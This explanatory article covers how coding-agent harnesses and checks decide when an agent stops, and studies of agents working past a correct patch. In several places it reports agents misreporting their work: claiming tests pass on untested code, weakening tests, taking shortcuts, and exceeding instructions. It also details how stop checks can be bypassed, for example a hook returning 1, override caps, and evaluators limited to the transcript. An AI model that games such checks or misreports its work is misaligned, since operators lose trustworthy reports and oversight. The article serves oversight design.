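# How autonomous coding agents decide to stop, and whether people can check the decision

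## What does it mean for a coding agent to stop?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a code repository by repeatedly calling tools and reading their output. An operator, the person or team that sets the task and is responsible for the result, types a request such as "fix the failing tests". The agent opens files, edits them, runs commands, and at some point stops and gives a short summary of its work. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI and the open-source OpenHands all work this way.

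A coding agent's run may end because the agent judges its work complete, because it cannot get any further, because the money ran out, or because somebody pressed cancel. An operator who comes back to a changed repository and a closing message therefore cannot conclude that the work is done just because the agent stopped. Even when the agent does judge its work complete, it may be relying on a test that it ran before its last edit.

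The stop decision is the event that ends a run or hands control back to a person, whether the model, the software around it or a second model causes it. The term includes crashes, although a crash isn't really a decision, because operators can have trouble telling a crash from a deliberate stop.

### One cycle of the loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the model's tool calls, such as opening a file or running a test. The harness also keeps the history and can end or restart the work.

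Bolin (2026), who works on Codex at OpenAI, describes the cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the working directory and the operator's request, then sends it to the model. The model replies either with a message for the user or with a request for a tool call, for instance to run `ls` and return the list of files. If the reply requests a tool, the harness executes the call, appends the request and its output to the history, and sends the longer history back to the model to repeat the cycle.

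Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for building on Claude Code, gives a short example of a whole run. The operator asks for a fix to the failing tests in a file called `auth.ts`. In the first turn, the model calls a tool to run the test suite, which shows three failures. In the next, it reads the source file and the test file. It then edits the source and runs the suite again, and all three tests pass. Its last reply contains no tool call, only a statement that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. The harness delivers that statement to the operator along with the cost of the run.

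The transcript, also called a trajectory in research papers, is the ordered record of every message, tool call and tool output in the run. During the run, the transcript, or something close to it, is also the model's working memory. The model has no other memory of the run between calls, so any information from the run that it uses to decide whether to stop must be in the history that the harness sends.

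That history has a size limit, called the context window. When a long run approaches the limit, the harness compacts the history by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the process. Details of early test runs could also be lost, so the summary the agent works from may record that the tests passed but not which tests ran or what the code looked like at the time.

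### How the loop ends

By default, the loop continues while the model's replies contain tool calls and ends with the first reply that contains none. Codex, Claude Code and Copilot CLI all follow this rule. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes Copilot CLI's harness as "purely mechanical" and says the model determines when to stop.

Other harnesses use a more deliberate signal. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examines how seventeen agent frameworks determine whether to run another cycle or stop. Some give the model a dedicated tool, with a name like "submit" or "finish", that only ends the run. Some search the model's text for a fixed marker. In a smaller group, ordinary program code ends the loop when a condition in the program's own state holds. Many frameworks also cap the number of cycles as a backstop. The small research agent mini-SWE-agent uses a variant of the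 marker. According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025), its loop ends when the output of a shell command begins with a set completion phrase, so the model finishes by printing that phrase.

By default, a coding agent stops when its reply contains no tool call. This rule checks the text of the reply, not the state of the repository, so the agent can stop before the task is complete. An operator may still assume that the work is finished. To close this gap, operators can add their own checks, such as a script that runs when the agent is about to stop or a second model that checks whether a goal has been met.

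Product documentation sometimes treats ending a turn and finishing the task as the same thing. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, a guide for Codex users, the loop ends when the task is complete or the user cancels it. Bolin writes, more exactly, that the closing message often answers the request but may also be a follow-up question, and that the harness treats either one as a termination state. An agent that asks "Should empty input return an error or an empty list?" has ended its turn just as it would after finishing the job.

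GitHub's Copilot CLI makes this distinction in its event names. It emits `session.idle` every time the loop ends, which means only that the agent is ready for another message. It emits `session.task_complete` when the model explicitly signals that the whole task is complete, which may never happen in ordinary interactive use. Even this second event reflects only the model's assessment of the work and doesn't require a test result.

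### Four endings that can look alike

A coding agent might be given a small task, such as fixing a parser (a program that turns text into structured data) that crashes when its input is empty.

Ideally, the agent fixes the crash, judges the work complete and stops. Completing the work does not always require an edit. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a test condition in which the code already handles empty input correctly. In that case, the agent should check the code, report that the bug does not exist, and leave the code unchanged.

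An agent may also stop because it is blocked. In another condition that Chen and colleagues tested, the crash is real but the filesystem is read-only, so the agent cannot edit the file, and only someone with more authority can change that. Stopping is again correct, but the agent should ask the operator for help. Ending a run this way is an escalation. Chen and colleagues gave some of their agents a tool for it, `escalate_to_human`, which closes the run and files a ticket. The ticket has fields for the obstacle, the evidence for it, the attempts at recovery, the help the agent needs and the condition under which work can resume.

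An agent can also be partly blocked. For example, it may be able to add a guard against empty input but unable to read the test files, so the fix may well be right but nobody has checked it. In the same benchmark, the agent can set `verified=false` in the completion tool to submit such work and report that it is unchecked. Most of the harnesses above have no equivalent in their basic stop signal, so any such report has to go in the text of the closing message.

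A run can also end because it reaches a budget. The harness counts cycles or money and halts the run at a limit, regardless of the agent's progress. Anthropic sets no limit by default but recommends one for production use. In its `auth.ts` example, a cap of two tool-using turns would have ended the run after the agent had read the files but before it had changed anything. Since version 2.1.217 of Claude Code, reaching the spending cap also halts any helper agents running in the background. A budget stop is not evidence of the code's quality, because the agent may have been one edit short of a fix or may have had a correct one for some time.

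Finally, an error or a person can interrupt the run, such as when the connection to the model fails, the process crashes, or the operator cancels. Some interruptions are only pauses. OpenAI's *Results and state*, a page for developers who build agents, treats a run waiting for human approval as unfinished, because the run returns its current state but no final answer. OpenHands also has separate statuses for conversations that are paused and those awaiting confirmation, and counts neither as the end of a run.

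All four endings can leave behind some changed files and a last message. Status labels help distinguish them, but they don't match the four cases exactly. Anthropic lists five result types: success, turn limit, cost limit, an error during execution, and a failure to produce output in a required format. None means "blocked". If the model writes that it cannot proceed and requests no tool, the loop ends by the same rule as for a finished task, and the documentation suggests that the harness labels both a success.

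Budget stops can be similarly hard to detect. SWE-agent, an early research agent, has a submit command for ending a run normally. According to notes published by 0bserver07, when a run in the original experiments passed its cost limit, the harness automatically submitted the existing edits. Someone who sees only the submitted patch cannot tell whether the agent submitted it or the harness did so because the run had passed its limit.

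When Wang and colleagues read the OpenHands source code in August 2026, they found that a reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to `FINISHED`, which the code defines as having completed the current task. A separate detector assigns another status, `STUCK`, to runs that cannot proceed. A model that replies without a tool call halfway through a task therefore gets the label meant for completion. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, three text-only replies in a row instead count as an ending forced by the harness, in the same category as an exhausted budget. The meaning of a label depends on the harness that assigns it, so an operator who switches products cannot assume that "finished" means the same thing in both.

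### The parser run

We can know which of the four endings occurred without knowing whether the stop was justified. In an invented but ordinary run, an agent must fix a parser that crashes on empty input, in a repository with 40 tests. The harness ends a run only when the model calls a submit tool, so the report and the stop are separate steps.

| Step | What the agent does | Code in the repository | Latest test result |
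|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Reads files | Original | None |
| 5 | Edits the parser | Version A | None |
| 7 | Runs the tests | Version A | All 40 pass, on version A |
| 9 | Edits the parser again | Version B | All 40 pass, on version A |
| 11 | Reports "all 40 tests pass" | Version B | All 40 pass, on version A |
| 12 | Calls the submit tool and stops | Version B | All 40 pass, on version A |

In the steps that the table leaves out, the agent only reads files. The tests are real and they passed, but none of them ran on version B, which is the version the operator receives. The edit at step 9 may have just renamed a variable, or it may have brought the crash back.

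A second weakness in the run is that the 40 tests may not include a case with empty input. They are self-tests, meaning that the agent runs them during its own work and can read their output. Researchers who want to know whether a fix is right therefore use hidden tests, which they keep from the agent and run afterwards. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) point out in *Termination Lag* that an agent that cannot see the hidden tests must rely on its own evidence to tell whether its patch is correct. They argue that a score on the final patch alone mixes up the ability to produce a correct fix with the ability to recognize that the fix is complete.

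Their method separates the two by saving the state of the repository after every step and later running the hidden tests on each distinct version, without giving the agent any feedback. For the parser run, this would give separate verdicts on versions A and B. An operator doing ordinary work has no hidden tests and usually no saved copy of every intermediate version.

### Seeing a run and auditing it

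What the operator would need in order to notice that the final code was never tested depends on who asks about it and when.

Transparency here means what the operator can see during the run and just after it: the commands, the list of changed files, and the closing message. Auditability means whether someone else, perhaps a colleague investigating a failure a month later, can reconstruct the stop decision and check it. The two overlap, but a system can have either without the other. For example, a harness might write every event to disk but show only one sentence on screen, so the run could be audited later even though the operator saw almost nothing of it.

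Conversely, existing tools can provide information during a run that the saved record omits. According to GitHub, Copilot CLI sends `session.idle` to the application live but doesn't save it to disk, whereas it saves `session.task_complete` in the event log. OpenHands has an `ask_agent` function that lets an operator question the agent and, by design, doesn't add the exchange to the event history. Someone watching the parser run could ask whether the final version has been tested and might get an honest answer, but a later investigator would find neither the question nor the reply.

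In the parser run, the agent made its last edit after its last test. To see this problem, the operator first needs the order of events. A list that shows "edited parser" and "40 tests passed" without their order would not reveal it, since both entries are true.

The order of edits and test runs is enough to show whether a test result covers the final code only if the list of edits is complete. Agents change files through shell commands as well as editing tools, and a test command can also rewrite files. A safer record links each test result to the exact version of the code tested, for example with a fingerprint of the files, so that a reader can compare the versions at steps 7 and 12. If they differ, the result from step 7 does not cover the code that the operator received, however the change was made.

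*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) opens with a case in which the tests pass and a reviewer looks over a compact diff, but the available record may not show whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour. Jarmak argues that neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole of a large codebase, so this evidence is missing unless the surrounding system records it. In her reference design, an agent's report that it has finished can make its work ready for checking, but only independently observed evidence can mark the work complete.

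The operator could sensibly skip the investigation and rerun the 40 tests on version B. This would show whether the delivered code passes them now, but not whether the agent had good grounds to stop. If version B passes, the agent was lucky at step 12, and an operator who sees only the passing result has no reason to expect the next run to end differently.

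## What decides whether the agent continues or halts?

In the parser run, the agent called the submit tool and the harness ended the run without further checks. An operator can instead set the harness to send the agent back to audit its own work, get a second model's verdict, or run a script.

These arrangements differ in how much of the decision they leave to the model that does the work, and in how they fail. An invented task makes them easier to compare. An operator wants to move a repository's login code, the auth module, from an old session library to a new one, and tells the agent to "migrate the auth module until its tests pass". Nine places in the code call the old library. The 25 tests in the folder `test/auth` cover eight of them, and no test covers the ninth, which handles password resets.

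OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their goal features in terms of turns. A turn here is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing back control, which may include dozens of tool calls. The turns in Anthropic's `auth.ts` example were shorter, because each round of tool use counted as one.

### The working model stops by itself

If the operator adds no stopping rules, the model alone decides when to stop. It ends the run by printing a completion phrase in mini-SWE-agent, or by replying without a tool call in OpenHands.

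Claude Code's auto mode approves tool calls within a turn, so the agent can work for long stretches without asking for anything. Auto mode doesn't start new turns, and according to Anthropic the model still stops when it judges the work done.

In the migration, the agent could convert five of the nine call sites, explain its plan for the rest, and stop, and the harness would accept that. VentureBeat opens an article on goal features with a similar case. A migration agent finished its run and its pipeline appeared to pass, but several pieces of the code had never been compiled, and nobody noticed for days. The article names neither the company nor the agent, so the case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

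When an agent stops too early, the operator usually types "keep going". OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* recommends goals to people who send that message after every turn.

### The same model audits itself: goals in Codex

OpenAI added a `/goal` command to Codex's command-line program in version 0.128.0. On 30 April, Willison traced the feature mainly to two prompts that the harness injects at the end of a turn (*Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, 2026). OpenAI made the command generally available on 21 May (gihyo.jp, 2026). Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists 0.170.0, from 18 November, as the newest version, and the notes since late October list no change to goals.

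The operator types `/goal` and an objective, which OpenAI treats as both the starting prompt and the criterion for completion. The harness stores the objective with the thread (Codex's word for a session and its history), along with a status, a running count of tokens and time, and an optional token budget. Tokens are the small chunks of text that providers count to measure a model's use. The agent then works through a turn as usual. When the turn ends, the harness checks that the goal is active and within budget, that the thread is idle, and that no message from the operator is waiting. If so, it starts another turn automatically.

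OpenAI's guide describes a check after every finished turn, and two readings of the source code agree. A third, patleeman's *Codex /goal Implementation* (2026), concluded from the original April code that the harness continues only once for each outside trigger, such as a resumed thread. OpenAI's account is the better authority because OpenAI makes Codex.

The new turn opens with a hidden message called the continuation prompt. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, a Chinese-language analysis of the source code by 60ke, quotes much of it. The prompt repeats the objective and the state of the budget. It instructs the model to keep to the full objective and not to redefine success around a smaller task. Before deciding that the goal is achieved, the model must treat completion as unproven, derive concrete requirements from the objective, and verify them against the current state of the code. Finding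 no obvious remaining work does not count as proof.

*Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes this audit as a checklist that pairs each requirement with evidence and excludes indirect signs of success. For the migration, the model might pair "the tests pass" with the output of a fresh run of `test/auth`, and "the module uses the new library" with the results of a search for remaining imports of the old one.

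The model reports its conclusion through a tool called `update_goal`. Other tools let it read the current goal and, only when somebody has explicitly asked for one, create a goal. Only the operator or the harness can pause or resume a goal. In the April code that patleeman summarized, `update_goal` accepted a single value, "complete". In the apparently later code that 60ke read, it also accepts "blocked", but the continuation prompt allows this only after the same obstacle has come up in at least three consecutive goal turns. An agent that finds the filesystem read-only on its first attempt must therefore encounter the same problem in the next two goal turns before it may report that it is blocked. The rule uses extra tokens, but it discourages the model from giving up at the first difficulty.

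The audit's written requirements are demanding, but the model that did the work also carries out the audit. In both readings of the code, the only argument that `update_goal` takes is the new status. The model doesn't have to attach a test result, and neither reading describes a step in which the harness looks for one. OpenAI writes in its guide that the evidence decides whether the work is done. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* makes the weaker claim that Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has reached the stopping condition. That is closer to how the mechanism works, since evidence affects the outcome only if the model looks for it and reads it correctly. The same page advises operators to treat a goal as a background task that they don't need to monitor, which relies heavily on the model's audit of its own work.

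In the migration, the model could misunderstand what the operator wanted. If it takes the objective to mean "make the 25 tests pass", it can audit that requirement correctly and still leave password resets on the old library. It could also misjudge the state of the code by relying on a test run from before its last edit, despite the instruction to check the current state.

The operator is partly to blame for the ninth call site, because "until its tests pass" names a check that doesn't cover the whole migration. OpenAI advises operators to state the outcome, the evidence that would prove it, what must not change, and what the agent should report if it gets stuck. A better goal would be a migration "verified by a search that finds no import of the old library and by a full pass of `test/auth`, without changes to any test". Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet*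 (2026) describes writing such goals as an iterative process, in which the company's engineers find shortcuts that a model takes and rule them out in the next version of the prompt.

A token budget can also end the loop. The harness adds up usage after each tool call. Once the total reaches the budget, the harness sets the goal's status to budget-limited and injects the other prompt that Willison noticed. This prompt tells the model to start no new substantive work, summarize its progress, identify what remains and leave the operator a clear next step. The model can finish its turn, so the final total can be somewhat above the budget.

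OpenAI keeps "budget-limited" separate from "complete" because running out of tokens is no evidence that the agent has reached the objective. Shi's *Codex Source Dive (II)* gives the example of an agent that has to bring a checkout page's latency below 120 milliseconds. When the budget runs out, the agent has cut latency from 180 to 130, which is useful progress but doesn't meet the goal. In the migration, a budget stop after seven call sites would leave a module that depends on both libraries and may not start. The separate status lets the operator tell this apart from a finished migration without reading the diff. The code that 60ke read also has a "usage-limited" status for system-wide limits, which are separate from the goal's own budget.

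A goal can also stall while its status remains active. If the model responds to a continuation prompt without calling a tool, the harness suppresses the next automatic turn so that the model doesn't keep using tokens without acting. Work then stops until the operator sends a message or some other event restarts it.

### A second model judges: `/goal` in Claude Code

Anthropic gave Claude Code a command of the same name, but it uses an evaluator, a separate model call, to judge whether the agent has met the stated goal. "The model doing the work is the worst judge of whether it's done," Sean Brownell, a solutions director at the software company Sprinklr, told VentureBeat in support of this approach.

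The `/goal` command is a shortcut for setting up a prompt-based Stop hook for the current session only. A Stop hook is a script or prompt that the harness runs when the agent is about to stop, and it can make the agent continue.

Suppose the operator types `/goal all tests in test/auth pass`. The condition is also the first instruction, so the agent starts at once. It converts five call sites, runs the tests, reports six failures and makes no further tool calls. The harness then sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, instead of returning control to the operator as it ordinarily would. This model, by default one from Anthropic's Haiku line, returns a verdict and a short reason.

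If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent begins another turn with the reason as guidance, for example "six tests in test/auth still fail". If it is "met", the harness clears the goal and records an achieved entry in the transcript. If it is "impossible", meaning the evaluator has judged that the condition can never hold, the harness clears the goal and records a failed entry with the reason. VentureBeat reported only two possible verdicts when it covered the command, so "impossible" was probably added later.

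The harness skips this evaluation while background work is running. If the agent starts the test suite in the background and ends its turn, evaluating then would produce a verdict before the test result is available. Claude Code waits, delivers the result to the agent as a new turn, and evaluates at the end of the next turn that finishes with no background work running. Once background work has delayed the goal for 30 minutes, a check-in is due, in which the harness prompts the agent to read the output of its running tasks and fix or stop any that are stuck. Later check-ins come at longer intervals.

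The agent can also keep replying to the evaluator's "not yet met" without using any tools. After several such turns in a row, the harness stops the loop, prints a warning and returns control to the operator. The goal remains set, and evaluation resumes after the operator's next message.

The evaluator judges only what the conversation shows, and it runs no commands and reads no files itself. Anthropic therefore recommends conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, with a stated check such as "`npm test` exits 0". A condition like "the code is secure" would leave the evaluator with little evidence except the agent's opinion.

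This limits what the second model can correct in the migration. Suppose that on its second turn the agent gets all 25 tests to pass, then tidies up a shared file and stops. The evaluator cannot run the tests to find out whether they still pass, but it has the test output and could find the later edit by reading carefully. It might notice the edit, answer "not yet met" and request another test run, or it might see "25 passed" and answer "met".

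If the agent tested only part of the folder and the output shows "14 passed", the evaluator can't count the tests in `test/auth` unless a listing appears in the conversation. It is even less able to check the password-reset page, because the operator's condition doesn't mention that page and the agent may never have opened the file.

The evaluator could also be wrong in the other direction. If the tests need a database that somebody has switched off, the condition is unmet but not impossible, since a person could switch the database back on. None of the three verdicts means "waiting for help", so the evaluator either keeps sending the agent back to an obstacle it cannot remove or judges the goal impossible and ends the run.

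Brownell argues for separating the builder from the judge, and a separate evaluator has the advantage that it reads the conversation fresh and did not make the agent's earlier claims. But the evaluator is a smaller model, and it relies on the agent it is judging for its evidence. The Codex model, by contrast, can open the files during its audit. Neither company's documentation has figures on which arrangement is right more often.

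### A script runs before the agent may stop

With a command Stop hook, a script decides whether the agent may stop, instead of a model. The operator writes the script and registers it in a settings file, and Claude Code runs it whenever the agent finishes responding. For the migration, the script could run the tests in `test/auth` and search the code for imports of the old library. The result is an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. If the code is 0, the agent may stop, and if it is 2, the harness sends the agent back to work with the script's error message, which might name a file that still imports the old library.

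This removes the weakness of the parser run, because the script tests the files as they stand when the agent tries to stop, including any edits the agent made after its own last test. A script can still run too soon if a background task is changing files, so Claude Code gives the hook a list of the tasks in progress.

The script catches the ninth call site only if the operator thought to include the search. A script that only runs the 25 tests lets the agent stop while password resets still use the old library, as either kind of goal would. It would also accept a test that the agent had weakened to make it pass.

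An operator who registers the bare test command as a Claude Code hook gets a check that never blocks the agent from stopping. By Unix convention, a program that fails returns exit code 1, and common test runners follow this convention. Claude Code treats a 1 as a fault in the hook, not as a sign that the work failed the tests, so it lets the agent stop, just as it does when the tests pass and the command returns 0. Anthropic warns that hooks meant to enforce a policy should return 2.

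The agent may also stop when the script is missing, crashes or exceeds its time limit. Since version 2.1.295, operators can set the `onFailure` field so that a broken hook blocks the action it was meant to check, but the field has no effect on Stop hooks. Anthropic explains that a block would send the agent back to work, and the agent cannot repair a hook that won't run. This is reasonable, but it means the agent stops after a broken check just as it does after a successful one.

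Claude Code can end a turn even when a working Stop hook script blocks it. After Stop hooks have made the agent continue eight times in a row, Claude Code overrides the next block. Operators can raise this cap. Each tool call resets the count, so an agent that keeps editing and failing can continue until its budget runs out. But an agent that lacks a password for the new session service, and only repeats that it cannot proceed, stops on its ninth attempt with the tests still failing.

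Codex also has a Stop hook that can prevent the agent from stopping. In the commit *stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics*, a demonstration script blocks the agent's first attempt to stop and allows the next one to avoid a loop.

Anthropic also offers agent hooks, which fall between a script and the `/goal` evaluator. An agent hook starts a second agent, which can read and search files for up to 50 turns before it returns a verdict. This second agent could find the password-reset page by itself. Anthropic labels agent hooks experimental and recommends command hooks for production.

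Spotify also uses scripts to control what happens after the agent stops. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, from December 2025, describes agents that change code across thousands of software components without direct supervision. Programs called verifiers format, build and test each change. Which verifiers are activated depends on the contents of the repository. For example, a `pom.xml` file activates the verifier for the Java build system Maven. The agent sees only a general tool for verifying its work, not the details of how it works.

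The agent can call this tool at any time. Even if it doesn't, all the relevant verifiers run before it opens a pull request (a formal proposal to merge a change). With Claude Code, Spotify uses the Stop hook to run them. If a verifier fails, the user gets an error message instead of a pull request. In the migration, an agent that gave up with three failing tests would still stop, but its operator wouldn't get a plausible-looking pull request to review.

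Spotify's engineers consider a missing pull request a minor annoyance. A pull request that fails the company's automated checks is worse, because somebody has to decide whether to fix half-broken code. The engineers worry most about an incorrect change that passes every check, and they name thin test coverage as one cause. The forgotten password-reset page would be an example.

Build and test scripts also cannot detect whether the agent did something that nobody asked for. Spotify therefore added a model as a judge, which runs after the verifiers. It receives the original prompt and the diff, whereas the `/goal` evaluator reads the agent's conversation. Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent corrected course in half of those cases, which leaves roughly one session in eight with an unresolved objection.

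Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge when it published these figures, so they show how often the judge objected but not how often it was right. A judge that reads diffs can also miss work the agent left undone. For example, if the agent never touched the password-reset page, the page doesn't appear in the diff.

### The harness ends the run

Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to a Claude Code goal. The agent reports its progress against the clause, and the evaluator model judges from the conversation whether the agent has reached the limit. Operators can easily mistake this clause for a firm cap, which has to come from the harness.

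Unlike the budget in Codex, a firm cap also stops the agent without giving the model a chance to describe the state of the work. If the cap interrupts the migration between two edits, the operator may have to work out from the diff which call sites the agent had converted.

Errors also end runs. When a goal is set, Claude Code clears it after errors that the operator has to fix: a login failure that Claude Code can't resolve, an exhausted credit balance, a conversation too long for compaction to fix, or loss of access to the model. The goal stays set after other errors. Since version 2.1.269, interactive sessions retry up to three times when a server is overloaded or a connection drops, and then pause. When the operator's account reaches a usage limit, the goal pauses immediately because another attempt would fail.

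The Stop hook also doesn't run when the operator interrupts the agent or when a turn ends in an API error, meaning that the call to the model failed. After an API error, Claude Code runs a different hook, `StopFailure`, and ignores its result. If the connection fails halfway through the migration, the script that would have reported the failing tests never runs, and the operator is left with unchecked code.

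An interrupted run can resume later. An update of 31 October 2026 to OpenAI's Codex app let people who reopened it after a crash choose whether to resume their interrupted chats or keep them paused. Version 26.1106, which Releasebot dates to 10 November, automatically resumes eligible local chats that were active in the past 24 hours, so the software now makes that decision instead of the operator.

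| Mechanism | Who decides | On what evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added check | The working model | Whatever it has in its history or chooses to look up | It stops early, or relies on an old test result |
| Goal in Codex | The working model, after a self-audit | Files, test output and other results that it consults | It misreads the objective or audits carelessly, and `update_goal` requires no proof |
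| `/goal` in Claude Code | A smaller, separate model | The conversation only | It accepts partial or outdated output, or calls a removable obstacle impossible |
| Command Stop hook | The operator's script | Commands that it runs on the current files | It checks too little, or it breaks or returns 1 and the agent stops anyway |
| Spotify's verifiers and judge | Scripts, then a model | Build and test results, then the prompt and the diff | They pass a wrong change where tests are thin and the diff looks reasonable |
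| Turn, token or cost limit | The harness | A count | It cuts off unfinished work, or work that was already correct |
| Error or interruption | A failed service or a person | None about the code | It leaves changes that no Stop hook has checked |

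## Do agents stop at the right point?

A coding agent can stop too late, after the code has been correct for some time, or too early, while the code is still wrong. The agent cannot be sure which it has done, but researchers can check afterwards, as they did in four studies from October and November 2026. In two of them, some agents kept working on correct code. In the third, some persisted against obstacles they could not remove, and in the fourth, some gave up on faulty work with more than an hour left.

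### Work after the first correct patch

Cim and colleagues measured how long agents carry on after they have solved the task. They ran five models on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which an agent must resolve an issue that somebody reported in a real repository. A step in their study is one round of the loop: the model's reasoning, its action and the tool's output. F is the first step at which the agent's patch (its accumulated changes to the code) passes the hidden tests, and S is the step at which the agent stops. The termination lag is the number of steps in between:

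TL = S − F

The normalized termination lag is the same quantity as a share of the whole run:

NTL = (S − F) / S

In a hypothetical run, an agent produces its first correct patch at step 30 (F) and stops at step 48 (S). The lag is 18 steps, so 37.5% of the run (18/48) comes after the problem is solved. These values of F and S match the medians for Qwen3-Coder, an open model, on the Python benchmark SWE-bench Verified. But its median lag is 16 steps and its median share is 35%, because a median of differences need not equal the difference between medians.

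| Model and benchmark | Median lag in solved runs | Median share of the run after the first correct patch | Runs that reached a correct patch but ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 16 steps | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 18 steps | 37% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 57 steps | 60% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 56 steps | 54% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 6 steps | 36% | 4% |

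The first four rows are the study's core settings, where the median share ranges from 35 to 60%. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a median lag of only 10 steps on Verified, but its runs were short, so this was still 54% of the run.

Agents spent 48 to 63% of the steps in the lag verifying their work, which includes running tests, writing new test scripts and building the project. Reading files and reviewing changes took another 15 to 29%. Further edits to the source took only 2 to 6%, except for the open model Seed-OSS on the harder SWE-bench Pro tasks, where they took 19%.

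Working past the first correct patch costs money because the harness sends a growing history at each step. In the core settings, that history typically grew by 28 to 78% between the first correct patch and the end of the run. In 1 to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and ended with a wrong one. On the multilingual benchmark, Laguna-XS.2 broke and then repaired a correct patch in another 31% of such runs.

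The lag can't measure how useful checking is. It starts once the patch passes the hidden tests, so anything the agent does afterwards can only preserve the score or lower it. If a check exposes a bug and leads to the first passing patch, that check happens before the lag starts and isn't counted in it.

### A rule that waits for two passing tests

*Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents do after their first passing self-test, an event they can see. It covers about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified. The main model, Qwen3.6-27B, had a passing self-test in 60% of its runs with mini-SWE-agent. It then ran 18 more commands, which made up 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80 to 87% of those runs, it submitted the same patch it had when the self-test first passed.

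The researchers tested what would have happened if the agent had stopped earlier, using a method they call anytime evaluation. They restored the original code, replayed the recorded commands without calling the model, and saved the patch after each command. They then ran the hidden tests on every distinct patch and calculated the cost of the run up to that point. This shows what the agent would have submitted under any stopping rule and how much stopping there would have saved.

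The replay is valid only for rules that use information the agent had already seen and that do nothing except end the run or choose one of its patches, because the agent would have behaved as recorded up to the stop. A reworded prompt would change the agent's behaviour, so testing one requires new runs. The replay also has to reproduce the original states. The final patch matched the record in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, although this doesn't confirm every intermediate state.

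Comparing a stopping rule with the full run on the same recording removes most of the random variation between runs. Yang and colleagues calculate that with this method they need 56 tasks to detect a 2-percentage-point change in the share of tasks resolved. With independent runs, they would need about 1,200, more than the benchmark contains.

The simplest rule is to submit the patch as soon as one of the agent's own tests passes. With mini-SWE-agent, this saved 24 to 31% of the cost but lowered the share of tasks resolved by up to 3.9 percentage points. A more cautious rule, "twice passed", waits until the agent's tests have passed twice with no change to the patch in between. On 386 new runs, it saved 22.8% of the cost and lowered the share of tasks resolved by 1.0 percentage point.

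The researchers had decided in advance to call the rule harmless only if the 95% confidence interval excluded a loss of more than 2 points. It did not, so the study did not establish non-inferiority, and the rule could still lose more than 2 points. In an earlier analysis, the rule appeared to lose nothing, but that analysis overlooked changes the agent had staged in git (marked for the next commit) and so treated some finished patches as empty.

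The effect of such a rule on the share of tasks resolved, ΔQ, follows an exact identity:

ΔQ = −r · u · δ

Here r is the share of runs in which the rule fires, and u is the share of those runs in which the agent would have ended with a different patch without the rule. The net repair per change is δ. Among the runs whose final patch changed, it is the share that went from wrong to correct minus the share that went from correct to wrong. The rule can't affect the result if it never fires or if the agent would have submitted the same patch anyway.

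For example, the published figures for Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent are r = 0.88, u = 0.40 and δ = 0.08. Out of 100 runs, the rule ends 88 early. In about 35 of those, the agent would have changed its patch if it had continued, for a net gain of about three correct patches. The rule therefore loses 2.8 points (−0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08 = −0.028) and saves 54.2% of the cost.

With mini-SWE-agent, the same model gains about as much from each change (δ = 0.07) but changes its patch after the rule fires in only 10% of cases. Even if the rule fired in every run, the loss could not exceed 0.10 × 0.07, or 0.7 points. The reported loss over all recorded runs, including those the researchers used to design the rule, is 0.3 points. A stopping rule that barely lowers results in one harness can therefore lower them substantially in another. Operators can measure r and u from their own records, but they need hidden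 tests to measure δ. δ can also be negative. After the rule fired, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke more patches than it repaired, so stopping early raised its result by 0.9 points.

The rule also depends on recognizing when the agent runs a test. Qwen3-Coder issued only 34 recognizable test commands in 230 runs, and "twice passed" never triggered. Cim and colleagues found that the same model spent over 60% of its lag on verification, but they counted the agent's own test scripts, which Yang and colleagues found Qwen3-Coder uses to check its fixes. Accepting a successful script as a pass doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers tried this with Qwen3.6-27B, the two rules lost 8.7 and 5.7 points.

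A turn limit is a cruder way to save money. Yang and colleagues replayed a published rule that ends any run once it gets longer than three quarters of the agent's usual runs. It cut costs by 13 to 21% but lost 8 to 16 points. Submitting the current patch at the limit, instead of discarding the run, reduced the loss to at most 4.3 points.

### Asking the agent, and training it to stop

When Qwen3.6-27B first passed one of its own tests, Yang and colleagues asked whether it would submit now. It said yes in only 6 to 7% of 439 cases, and mostly went on to its next check without answering. In 61 to 72% of the cases where it continued, the patch already passed the hidden tests. Telling the agent from the start to submit as soon as the relevant tests passed cut the cost by just 8.4%, so the official prompt's request for extra testing explains little of the behaviour.

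A fresh judge, which was the same model in a new conversation containing only the issue, the current patch, and the command and output of the passing test, did somewhat better. Each run ended at the judge's first verdict to submit. The judge stopped 37% of runs, cutting cost by 14.0% and lowering the score by 0.5 points under the original scoring. On the same runs, "Twice passed" cut cost by 20.8% for the same loss. The judge was too cautious, with a verdict of more work needed on 160 of 272 patches that already passed the hidden tests.

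A fresh context alone was not enough for the judge to beat a simple count of passing tests. But the judge saw much less than Claude Code's `/goal` evaluator, which reads the whole conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how well that evaluator works.

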